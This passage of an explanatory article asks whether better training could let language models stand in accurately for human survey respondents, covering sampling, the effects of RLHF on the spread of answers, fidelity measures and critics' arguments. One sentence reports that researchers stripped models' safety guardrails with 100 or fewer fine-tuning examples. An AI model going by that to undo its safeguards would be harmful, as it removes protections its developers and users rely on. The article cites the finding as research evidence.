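# Can better training make language models accurate stand-ins for human research participants?

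## Simulated participants and how language models are trained

A simulated participant is a set of answers from a large language model that a researcher uses as if a human participant had given them. A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2022, social scientists, market researchers and pollsters have used these models to fill in questionnaires and play economic games in place of people. The terms "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents" usually refer to a large group of simulated participants, while a "digital twin" imitates one real person, whose earlier answers the researcher puts into the prompt.

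### One question, from prompt to answer

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked Canadians to judge a hardware store that raised the price of its snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. Respondents could call this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and about 82% chose unfair or very unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023).

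Their prompt began with a persona, a description of the person whose answer the model should give. Their personas were a few words long and ranged from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". The shovel story and the four options followed.

The model then computes a probability for every word that could come next, given all the text so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). (The unit is actually a token, which may be a fragment of a word.) After this prompt, the likely next words are the four options. Suppose the model gives 0.09 to "very unfair", 0.54 to "unfair", 0.225 to "acceptable" and 0.045 to "completely fair". The remaining 0.10 goes to everything else, such as the start of an explanation of supply and demand. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) calls the total for the valid options, here 0.90, the validity rate. Dividing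 each option's probability by this rate gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, which is the model's forecast of how people with this persona would answer.

A researcher can use the forecast directly. More often, the program draws one option at random according to the probabilities, and the draw counts as one simulated participant. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the top option. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which would raise "unfair" from 60% to about 83%. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists these two methods and a third, which is to ask the model what share of people would pick each option.

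Horton and his co-authors drew 100 answers at temperature 1 for each of 24 combinations of political persona and price. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, so the draws after the first added nothing. This is a problem for a method that treats each draw as another person.

### Where the practice came from and what people want it for

Aher and her co-authors posted their work in August 2022. They reran four classic studies with simulated people who differed in little more than title and surname ("Ms. Olson"). The studies included the Ultimatum Game, in which one player may reject another's division of a sum of money, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. A month later, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) coined the term "silicon sample". The researchers turned the records of individual respondents to the American National Election Studies,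 a long-running US survey, into short first-person autobiographies. Each text stopped at "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers read off the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to the two candidates.

The autobiographies solved a particular problem. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted opinions will not be either. If V is the vote and B the backstory, the share of votes in a population is

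P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

Argyle and colleagues took P(B), the mix of people, from the survey and used the model only for P(V | B). The correction therefore works only as well as the model predicts votes from backstories. Each simulated vote matched the corresponding respondent's vote in 85 to 89% of cases, depending on the election. In a further study on a wider set of survey questions, they compared only patterns across the whole sample, not individual answers.

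Horton's first draft followed in 2023, with a different justification. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational agent, by placing him in a situation and deducing what he would do. Horton suggested that a language model could serve as "*Homo silicus*", whose behavior in a situation economists could simulate instead of deduce.

Much of the appeal of simulated participants is their low cost. One of Argyle's studies cost $29. Meanwhile, polling people is getting harder. According to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey company Verasight, only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. The most modest use of simulated participants is in pilot studies, where a researcher tries out question wordings or estimates how many people the real study will need. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025),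 in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think the method is already good enough for pilots because a false lead does little harm at that stage. Marketing proposals also concentrate on pretests and pilots, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes a bolder hope among political campaigns, which is to run focus groups without any voters.

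Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reports proposals to simulate vulnerable people, who are hard to reach, in research on subjects such as suicide, so that no real person comes to harm. It also quotes Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, who calls the idea "so incredibly risky". One reason to agree with him is that when real participants are scarce, researchers have few human answers to check the simulation against.

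### What each stage of training rewards

The numbers 0.60 and 0.25 in the shovel example come from training, and a model may go through four kinds of training before it answers a survey.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty at each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. If texts that begin like the shovel prompt continue with "unfair" 60% of the time and "acceptable" 25% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities of exactly 0.60 and 0.25. A model that put nearly all its probability on "unfair" would incur large penalties in the other 40% of cases. Training at this stage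 therefore favors matching the spread of continuations in the training text, which may be quite different from the spread of people's opinions. A model with only this training, such as the GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used, is called a base model.

A base model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with approved replies. The same penalty now applies to the approved reply. If the approved replies to some type of question all take the same position, the model gets the lowest penalty by always taking that position.

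The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) explains that people rate the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and an algorithm then changes the language model so that it produces outputs with high predicted ratings. The usual version also penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point, with strength β. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's predicted rating, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, the earlier model might give "unfair" a probability of 0.60 and "acceptable" a probability of 0.25, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. If the reward model scores "unfair" one point higher and β is 0.5, the ratio becomes 2.4 × e², or nearly 18 to 1. No part of this objective compares the model's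 answers with how often people give them. Any spread that remains in the model's answers is due to the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together make up most of post-training, the process that turns a base model into an assistant. The steps vary between models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies OLMo-2, whose developers released the whole training pipeline. The base model first goes through instruction tuning, then through a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where answers can be checked, unlike answers to a question about the fairness of shovel prices.

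The conflict between being a good assistant and being a good simulated participant showed up early. Aher and her co-authors asked simulated members of the public for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. An assistant should get this right, but most people, asked without warning, would get it wrong. Most of the participants simulated by recent models such as GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 660°C. Earlier models did not have this flaw, and the researchers suspected that it came from the training that makes assistants truthful.

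The last kind, fine-tuning on human data, uses the same penalty as the first stage but different text. Each training example consists of a persona, a question and a real person's answer. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how people who share a persona actually split between answers. Unlike the earlier kinds of training, this rewards the model for what a stand-in needs to do. The model may still be inaccurate on new questions, so researchers keep some studies out of training and use them only as a test. The developers of Socrates, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, trained it on 170 social science experiments and held out another 40.

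### Three levels of fidelity

A simulation can be useless even if it is accurate in one sense. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. The paper defines three levels of fidelity, each more demanding than the last. Item-mean fidelity requires the average simulated answer to each question to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity requires the simulated answers to have the same spread and shape around that average as human answers do. Individual fidelity also requires each simulated person to deviate from the item mean as the real person does.

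The table shows five invented people who answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Question 1 asks how fair the shovel price is, and question 2 asks how much they trust their local newspaper. A perfect simulation would copy the "real" columns. In the "shuffled" columns, each person gets the real answers of the next person down, and Eva gets Ana's. In the "mean only" columns, everyone gets the mean answer to each question.

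| | Q1 real | Q1 shuffled | Q1 mean only | Q2 real | Q2 shuffled | Q2 mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dan | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Eva | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Correlation with real answers | 1 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 0 | undefined |

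Shuffling rearranges the same five numbers, so the mean, spread and shape of the distribution stay the same, but individual fidelity is lost. Ben, who trusts his newspaper completely, now appears to hardly trust it, and the correlation between real and simulated answers falls from 1 to 0 on both questions.

The simulation in the "mean only" columns has no differences between people, yet its average error over the ten answers is 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the shuffled simulation. Expressed as accuracy out of 100, the scores are 82 and 76. A simulation can therefore score better on average error despite having no individual differences, and researchers do rely on such scores without checking for this. Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that applied simulated participants and found that 35 checked only item means, while 11 went as far as checking distributions. Only six compared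 predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six used an average error or agreement score, and none reported how well the item mean alone would have done.

Which level matters depends on the purpose. Estimating average support for a policy requires the first, and describing how divided the public is requires the second. The third matters for predicting a particular customer or patient, and also for much ordinary social science, which studies how answers to different questions are related. In the table, people who find the price fairer tend to trust the newspaper less (the correlation is −0.5). The shuffle preserves this pattern only because it moves each person's two answers together. Shuffling each question separately would generally have destroyed the pattern too, while leaving every mean and spread exactly right. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) makes the same point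 about real simulations, which can match the aggregate well without preserving the relationships between individual answers.

### The failures, and the question they raise

Studies of simulated participants report five main failures.

1. Simulated answers to a question vary less than human answers do (loss of spread), to the point where, as Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center, some responses look nearly universal.
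2. Groups turn into caricatures, because the simulation exaggerates the differences between demographic groups, which the Pew researchers also found.
3. Predictions for a particular person follow that person's departures from the item mean only weakly, even when the persona is long and detailed.
4. Treatment effects, the differences in outcome that an intervention causes compared with a control group, can come out with the right sign and the wrong size.
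5. Results shift with the wording of the prompt and with other choices that the researcher makes, such as the four that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests: the model, the temperature, the amount of demographic detail and the way of presenting the answer scales.

Anthis and colleagues sort the difficulties into five challenges of their own and call all of them tractable. Others think the failures follow from what a language model is. The two sides disagree about which failures would remain under any feasible training, meaning training that uses human data somebody could collect and an objective developers know how to optimise.

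If one fine-tuned model reproduces the spread of human answers on held-out studies, then loss of spread is not built into language models. A model that fails shows only that one training method failed. The case for a permanent limit is stronger if base models already have the problem and more human data does not reduce it, and stronger still if there is a reason why no training could help. Missing information is such a reason. If two people fit the same persona but answer differently, the model receives the same prompt for both and must assign both the same probabilities. Training can at best make those probabilities match how often people who fit the persona give each answer, and telling the two people apart requires a longer persona.

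Some of the gap should not count against the model, because people do not always repeat their own answers. Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in deviations from the item mean was stable between the two occasions. That figure is the noise ceiling for those questions, so a model that reached it would account for all the stable variance in people's answers.

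## Arguments that the failures cannot be trained away

Papers on simulated participants often call a failure "inherent" or "fundamental", but they use these words for very different claims. The claim may be only that models fail because of how developers train them today, which leaves open whether other training would work. Or it may be that no program that predicts text could ever stand in accurately for a human participant. Critics blame the training objective, the data or the nature of a language model, and fixing one of these need not fix the others.

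### Outsiders' text and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, attribute the failures to both the training data and the training objective. On the data, they point out that web text is rarely labelled with its author's identity. Text that mentions a "blind person" may be written by someone blind, but may equally be written by a sighted journalist or relative. A model trained on such text and then asked to speak as a blind person will draw on everything people write about the blind. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal, meaning that answers resemble outsiders' ideas of a group more than the group's own account of itself.

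A hypothetical example shows why more text would not help. Suppose that 80% of blind people hold some opinion, but sighted writers attribute it to them only 30% of the time. If blind writers produce a fifth of the relevant text, the opinion appears in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will attribute the opinion to blind people 40% of the time, half the true figure, however much text of the same kind developers add.

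Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average of the penalty −log p over all words, where p is the probability the model gave each word. Wang and colleagues argue that this loss favors more likely outputs and so discourages a wide range of answers. Differences within a group, such as those between Black women and White women, then disappear, an effect they call flattening.

They tested both ideas in the summer of 2023 on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They prompted the models to speak from the perspective of one of 16 identities, which covered race, gender, age and disability. They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants, both group members answering for themselves and outsiders answering as they imagined a member would. All answers were free text, and the questions included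 what it is like to be a woman (or a member of another group) in American society today, what the person thinks about immigration, and whether a given message is offensive.

The researchers then checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more. They used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity on the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the outsiders' answers were closer in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive.

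In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as someone with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". To explain the more surprising result for White people, Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people in the same group on nearly every measure of diversity. When the researchers coded the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points.

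Two remedies helped a little. Author names do accompany text on the web, so the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. With a few exceptions, this brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, but it helped less for White men and women. The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4. Its sentences became incoherent, and only the count of unusual words and phrases reached the human level, because incoherent text contains many of them.

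The effect of names supports the misportrayal argument, but it also suggests that training on text whose authors' identities are known could fix the problem. Wang and colleagues say they make no claim about models trained that way, and they use "inherent" to refer to how developers train current models. Survey records link every answer to the person who gave it. The argument is therefore sound for models that learn from web text, but it does not extend to fine-tuning on human data if the data include enough members of the group.

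### What the loss does to a 70/30 split

The flattening argument has a more basic problem. Suppose that people who fit a persona split 70/30 between "unfair" and "acceptable", and that the model gives "unfair" the probability q. Its expected cross-entropy is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's split matches the people's. Using natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.61 nats if the model's split is 70/30 and 1.39 nats if it is 99/1. If the model gives the minority answer zero probability, the expected loss is infinite.

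This holds for any number of options. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, cross-entropy is the entropy of p, which the model cannot affect, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The loss favors likely outputs only in proportion to how likely they are. A program always chooses the single most likely answer when it generates text at temperature 0, but cross-entropy training does not encourage this.

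A weaker version of the argument still holds. Suppose a view makes up 2% of human answers and the model gives it 0.5%. That is a quarter of the true share, but it raises the model's expected loss by only about 0.013 nats. A model of limited size that has to predict the whole web may never correct such an error, because other corrections lower the loss more. This could explain why small minorities inside a group go missing. It doesn't explain well why a model would leave out two of five answer categories, and developers could counter the problem by giving the neglected group more weight in training.

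Researchers still commonly claim that the training loss itself makes models' responses too uniform. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that likelihood training suppresses marginal expressions and produces an "average persona". They reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the simulation with human data, nine of those checked the variance, and most of the nine found less variance in the simulation. Even Anthis and colleagues, who are optimistic about simulating people with language models, attribute part of the uniformity to next-word prediction.

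However, low variance in a finished assistant cannot show which stage of training caused it, and none of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested was a plain base model. They chose Wizard Vicuna because its developers had removed moralizing replies from its training data, but it still learned from replies that another model had written. If those replies were all alike, cross-entropy training would reproduce the sameness. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the even lower variance of the GPT models to alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers want.

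### What a reward does to the same split

Reinforcement learning is a more plausible cause. A model trained only to maximize expected reward would do best by putting all its probability on the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

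The usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model prevents a complete collapse. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the earlier model gives to answer y, π(y) for the new probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the new probabilities must sum to 1. To find the maximum, add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

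r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into one constant, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the same derivation and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted toward reward.

Suppose an earlier model has learned the 70/30 split correctly, and "unfair" earns one point more than "acceptable". If β is 0.5, the odds of "unfair" grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the split becomes roughly 95/5. At β = 1 it would be 86/14. At β = 0.1 the minority answer would have a probability of about 0.002%.

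GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under common settings the optimal solution to the training objective is a narrow distribution of outputs, so a better optimization algorithm would not help.

Another popular explanation uses the two directions of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on example answers minimizes the forward divergence D(p‖q), where p is the target and q is the model. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse, D(q‖p). The table shows both for a target of 70/30.

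| Model's split | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite | 0.36 |

Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model for leaving one out. It is called "mass-covering" because a model that cannot match the target exactly will spread its probability over all the common answers. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. Dropping the 30% minority completely gives a divergence of only 0.36 nats. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because a model that cannot match the target exactly may settle on one popular answer.

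Both divergences are zero at 70/30, so the choice of direction can explain flattening only when the model cannot reach its target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the labels transfer poorly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the target is no longer the human split. In the example above, the target is 95/5, and a model that reaches it exactly has lost most of the minority. The result depends mostly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward differences relative to the earlier probabilities.

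Developers control both of these. If raters have no preference between "unfair" and "acceptable", the two answers earn the same reward and training preserves the 70/30 split. Developers could also make any chosen distribution p the optimum by setting the reward to r(y) = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)). At β = 0.5, a model stuck at 95/5 would return to 70/30 if the minority answer earned about 1.05 points more than the majority answer.

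Developers can set such a reward only if they know the human split, so they still need data from people. General methods for restoring diversity do not remove this need. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes rescaling the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. That is useful for finding new molecules, one of the tasks in the paper, but it would make a model's answers split 50/50 on a question that divides the public 70/30.

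So the objective can cause flattening through the reward rather than the next-word loss, but developers are free to use a different objective for simulation.

### What text leaves out

Even if the training objective is right, the data may lack what a simulation needs. Anthis and colleagues note that internet text reflects what people say online, not what they do. For example, people may write that they would never shop at the store with the $20 shovels, and then buy one there.

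The shortage of behavioral data in web text matters less for opinion surveys, which record what people say. It is a serious gap for predicting behavior, but other records exist, and Anthis and colleagues mention purchase data from large companies and location data from millions of phones. A harder problem is that people also shade the truth in surveys and interviews to look good. A model trained on their answers will learn to do the same, and researchers can't correct it when there is no record of what people actually did.

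Training text also has gaps in who wrote it and when. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, observes that it overrepresents Western, educated, young and publicly expressive people, and contains far more recent text than older text. Wang and colleagues add that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. Researchers can collect answers from such people, but that means conducting the interviews the simulation was supposed to replace.

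Changes in people's attitudes over time are harder to train for. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, give the example of a model whose training data end before 2018, which would not predict how social media users' worries about privacy changed after March of that year. Developers can retrain the model, and Anthis and colleagues suggest putting recent news into the prompt. Neither step provides data on how people have reacted to something that happened yesterday. The model has to infer that from reactions to similar events, which may work well or badly depending on how similar they are.

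Agnew and colleagues are among the sternest critics of simulated participants, but they treat most of these failures as practical obstacles and base their case on other objections. The obstacles they list are false statements by models, outdated values, the neglect of minority opinions, and the inability of text to replace measures such as reaction time or pupil dilation. They say that these are not inherent flaws of generative models and that technical progress may overcome them entirely.

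### Words without meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that the failures come from how language models generalize. A machine learning system can be expected to do well on new data that resemble its training data. Because a language model receives everything as a sequence of tokens, they argue, resemblance depends on similar tokens rather than similar meaning. Replacing "raised" with "lowered" in the story of the snow shovels changes the moral question while leaving the text almost the same. Psychologists run studies because they do not know how people will respond to a new situation, so a simulation would have to generalize by meaning. Schröder and colleagues see no reason to expect language models to do that. In their own test, language models reacted less than people did when a small rewording changed what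 a moral scenario meant, which is consistent with this argument.

The step from "there is no guarantee" to "we should not expect it" is weak. A story in which a store lowers its prices continues differently from one in which it raises them, so a model has to distinguish "lowers" from "raises" to predict the next sentence well. Next-word prediction therefore pushes models to track meaning. Lin, who also opposes replacing participants, accepts that language models represent words in a way that depends on context and captures nuances of meaning.

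Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and antonyms. If the tokens were the obstacle, making models larger should not help. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, also reports the economist Eva Vivalt's finding that language models predicted the outcomes of randomized trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. The argument is a good reason to retest a model on each new kind of question, but it does not show that the model will do badly.

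A more ambitious argument is mathematical. Schröder and colleagues summarize a proof by van Rooij and co-authors, which Lin also cites, that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as humans do to all possible inputs. Language models were trained from observations, so they must fail on some inputs. But a pollster does not need a model that is right about every possible input. A model that fails on some inputs could still perform well on nearly every survey anyone will run, or it could perform terribly. To use the proof against simulated participants, critics would have to show that the failures occur on questions researchers actually ask.

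### Lin's six fallacies

Lin names six fallacies in the idea of replacing human participants:

1. equating token prediction with human intelligence;
2. assuming that a language model represents the average human;
3. treating agreement between model and human answers as an explanation of the human mind;
4. attributing human qualities to the model;
5. treating identities such as "Black woman" as fixed and uniform;
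6. substituting model data for evidence from people.

Not all of them bear on whether a simulation can be accurate. The fifth is largely about prompts, and Lin's remedy is to prompt with a fuller persona, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. The second is partly about developers' goals. Developers build models to give accurate and helpful answers, ideally better than a typical person's, so nobody should assume their answers are average. Training with a different goal would change that.

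The first argument, made by Lin, is that human intelligence grows out of a body and a social life, while a language model's tokens refer to nothing in its experience. Lin compares the model to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about color but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Evidence from people blind from birth supports the comparison. They can infer much about how animals look, but their beliefs do not fully match those of sighted people, especially about color.

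The evidence shows a partial shortfall, though, which researchers can measure. Someone who lacks an experience may still be able to predict what others will say about it, as a childless pollster can forecast how parents will vote on a school tax. If a model's missing experience leads to wrong predictions, the errors will show up in comparisons with human answers. If it causes no errors, it hardly matters to the forecast, although it still matters to the philosophy of mind.

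The published version of the argument, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence, where a model's outputs match people's, from mechanistic equivalence, where the processes behind them match too. It also separates technical limits, which engineering can address, from conceptual ones, which come from the difference between statistical and biological intelligence. The third fallacy concerns mechanism. A digital and a mechanical clock show the same time, but opening one tells you little about how the other works. Likewise, a model that only predicts that people will resent the higher shovel price gives a psychologist no explanation of why they do.

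Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces much of the disagreement to whether a model must also reach its answers in the right way. Some researchers accept an opaque model if it has a good record of predictions. Others object that a flawed procedure can produce correct results. Their objection is practical as well as philosophical, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail when the question changes, and a good record on familiar questions would not reveal this in advance.

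### Forecasting opinion and measuring it

Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, considers what a poll is by distinguishing forecasts from measurements. A forecast predicts something that will later have a definite value, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. A measurement concerns something that exists now, such as the share of voters who would choose the candidate today, which Recht considers much fuzzier. Analysts can forecast an election without talking to voters. They have long used economic growth and the president's approval rating, and such forecasts can be very accurate without measuring anyone's opinion.

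By this standard, language models already do one of the two jobs well. "For prediction, LLMs are excellent," Recht writes, adding that the academic disputes are all about measurement, interpretation and whether what is being measured makes sense. Lin's example of the prompt "Mao Zedong was..." illustrates the difference between prediction and measurement. A model trained only on English text would probably continue more negatively than one trained only on text in simplified Chinese. Neither continuation measures the model's opinion of Mao, because it has none, but either could still be a good forecast of what certain people would say.

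Training cannot turn a forecast into a measurement, because a measurement requires some contact with the people concerned. If a scandal last week changed how people feel about price increases, a poll of a thousand people will detect the change, while a model trained last year will give last year's answer with no sign that anything is wrong. Recht admits that real polls are not purely measurements, because pollsters use models to correct for people who do not respond. The difference is therefore one of degree, but a poll with no respondents relies entirely on modeling.

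In describing a sixth fallacy, Lin argues that researchers cannot assume simulated answers represent a group and have to check them against answers from real people. But once they have the real answers, they no longer need the simulated ones. Schröder and colleagues attribute a similar argument to Harding and co-authors.

If this dilemma were decisive, it would rule out most instruments. A laboratory calibrates a thermometer at a few known temperatures and then trusts it at others. Similarly, a researcher could check a model on 40 held-out studies and rely on it for the next one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the new study resembles the 40. If they were surveys about prices, the check may carry over to another price survey. The dilemma is a serious problem for questions about a technology that nobody had heard of a year ago, and researchers often want answers to such questions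 most.

### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Everything so far concerns whether simulated answers are accurate, but Agnew and colleagues also object to accurate simulations. They reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants, from 13 papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a benefit, eight mentioned lower costs, eight more diverse data and six protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously, but argue that replacement conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding.

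Representation, in their sense, requires a process that responds to participants' interests, and inclusion requires giving participants some power. A person in a study can refuse a question, withdraw, complain, or tell a journalist that the study is unethical. A simulated participant can do none of this, and the power passes to whoever runs the model. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about speaking for others, recalling that researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of studying blind people. They also note that relatives and caretakers who spoke for people with autism favored medical treatment, while autistic people preferred accommodations and less stigma. They say their concerns about whom research excludes would remain even if models overcame the technical limitations.

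Agnew and colleagues' objection is weaker for most surveys, because they give participants very little power. The people who told Kahneman's team what they thought of the hardware store had no influence on pricing policy, so simulating a pilot of that question would not have deprived anyone of a say. Agnew and colleagues recognize that a lot of participation is shallow, and they defend the deeper kind. Their objection is strongest where taking part is the purpose, for example when an AI company asks the public how its models should behave. Better training does not answer the objection there, because even a perfect prediction of the public's answer would leave the public out of the decision.

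Their third value, understanding, is less about ethics. When a participant compares two website designs and marks a 2 on a seven-point scale to show a preference for the first, the researcher interprets the number by imagining being in the participant's place. Agnew and colleagues describe an alien that wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and happens to record a 2. The researcher cannot tell whether the alien prefers the first design or has preferences at all. This counts against treating a model's answer as the expression of an attitude, but the argument still allows researchers to treat it as a guess about what people would choose, because they can still imagine being in those people's place.

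### The case that the problems are tractable

Anthis and colleagues reply to the pessimists with a research agenda. They name five challenges: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy (answers that aim to please the user), alienness and generalization. They offer concrete remedies for the first three, such as putting long interviews into the prompt instead of a few demographic labels, or asking the model how a whole population would split.

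Correcting bias in simulations requires a different goal from the one developers have for assistants. Anthis and colleagues would judge a simulation by whether it matches the real population. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may simulate too many women as Fortune 500 executives, about 90% of whom were men in 2024.

Some researchers suggest reducing sycophancy by telling the model to predict people's answers as an expert would, rather than play the part of a participant. Fine-tuning could also weaken the model's assistant-like behavior. Other researchers have removed models' safety guardrails using 100 or fewer training examples, which suggests that some of what post-training adds is easy to undo. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a model that no longer refuses requests may still not reproduce the spread of human opinion.

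Many critics share this view of what is fixable. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists bias and poor memory among the "inherent" drawbacks of language models, but proposes richer data and more capable models as the solution. Anthis and colleagues cite Agnew and colleagues as objecting to simulation because of "problems such as diversity". Agnew and colleagues, however, count the lack of diverse opinions among the practical obstacles, and the agenda does not address their objection about power.

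Anthis and colleagues call the two remaining challenges, alienness and generalization, more fundamental. Alienness means a model produces humanlike results in unhumanlike ways. In studies of personality questionnaires, simulated answers matched broad human patterns but not the answers to individual items, and the correlations between personality traits were much too strong.

Generalization means staying accurate in populations and situations that existing research does not cover. Anthis and colleagues have no specific remedy for this challenge. They recommend better theories of how language models work and repeated testing as models improve, and they expect that larger and more varied data will let models simulate more human behavior. So when they call these two challenges "tractable", they are making a prediction about future research, whereas for the other three they mean that researchers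 already have methods to try.

They also describe a test that would help settle the matter. Researchers would publish predictions by a model and by human experts before collecting human data, then look separately at the results that people found hard to predict. The largest comparison Anthis and colleagues reviewed, which covered 70 experiments, did not report how GPT-4 performed on such hard-to-predict results.

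## What turning a model into an assistant does to its human likeness

Developers of open models often publish both the base model and the assistant they made from it. Because the two share pretraining, any difference in how well they predict people must come from post-training or from how researchers question them. Researchers can use such pairs to test the argument that post-training, rather than next-word prediction, narrows a model's answers.

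*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback collapses a model's range of opinions toward those of specific groups, according to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026).

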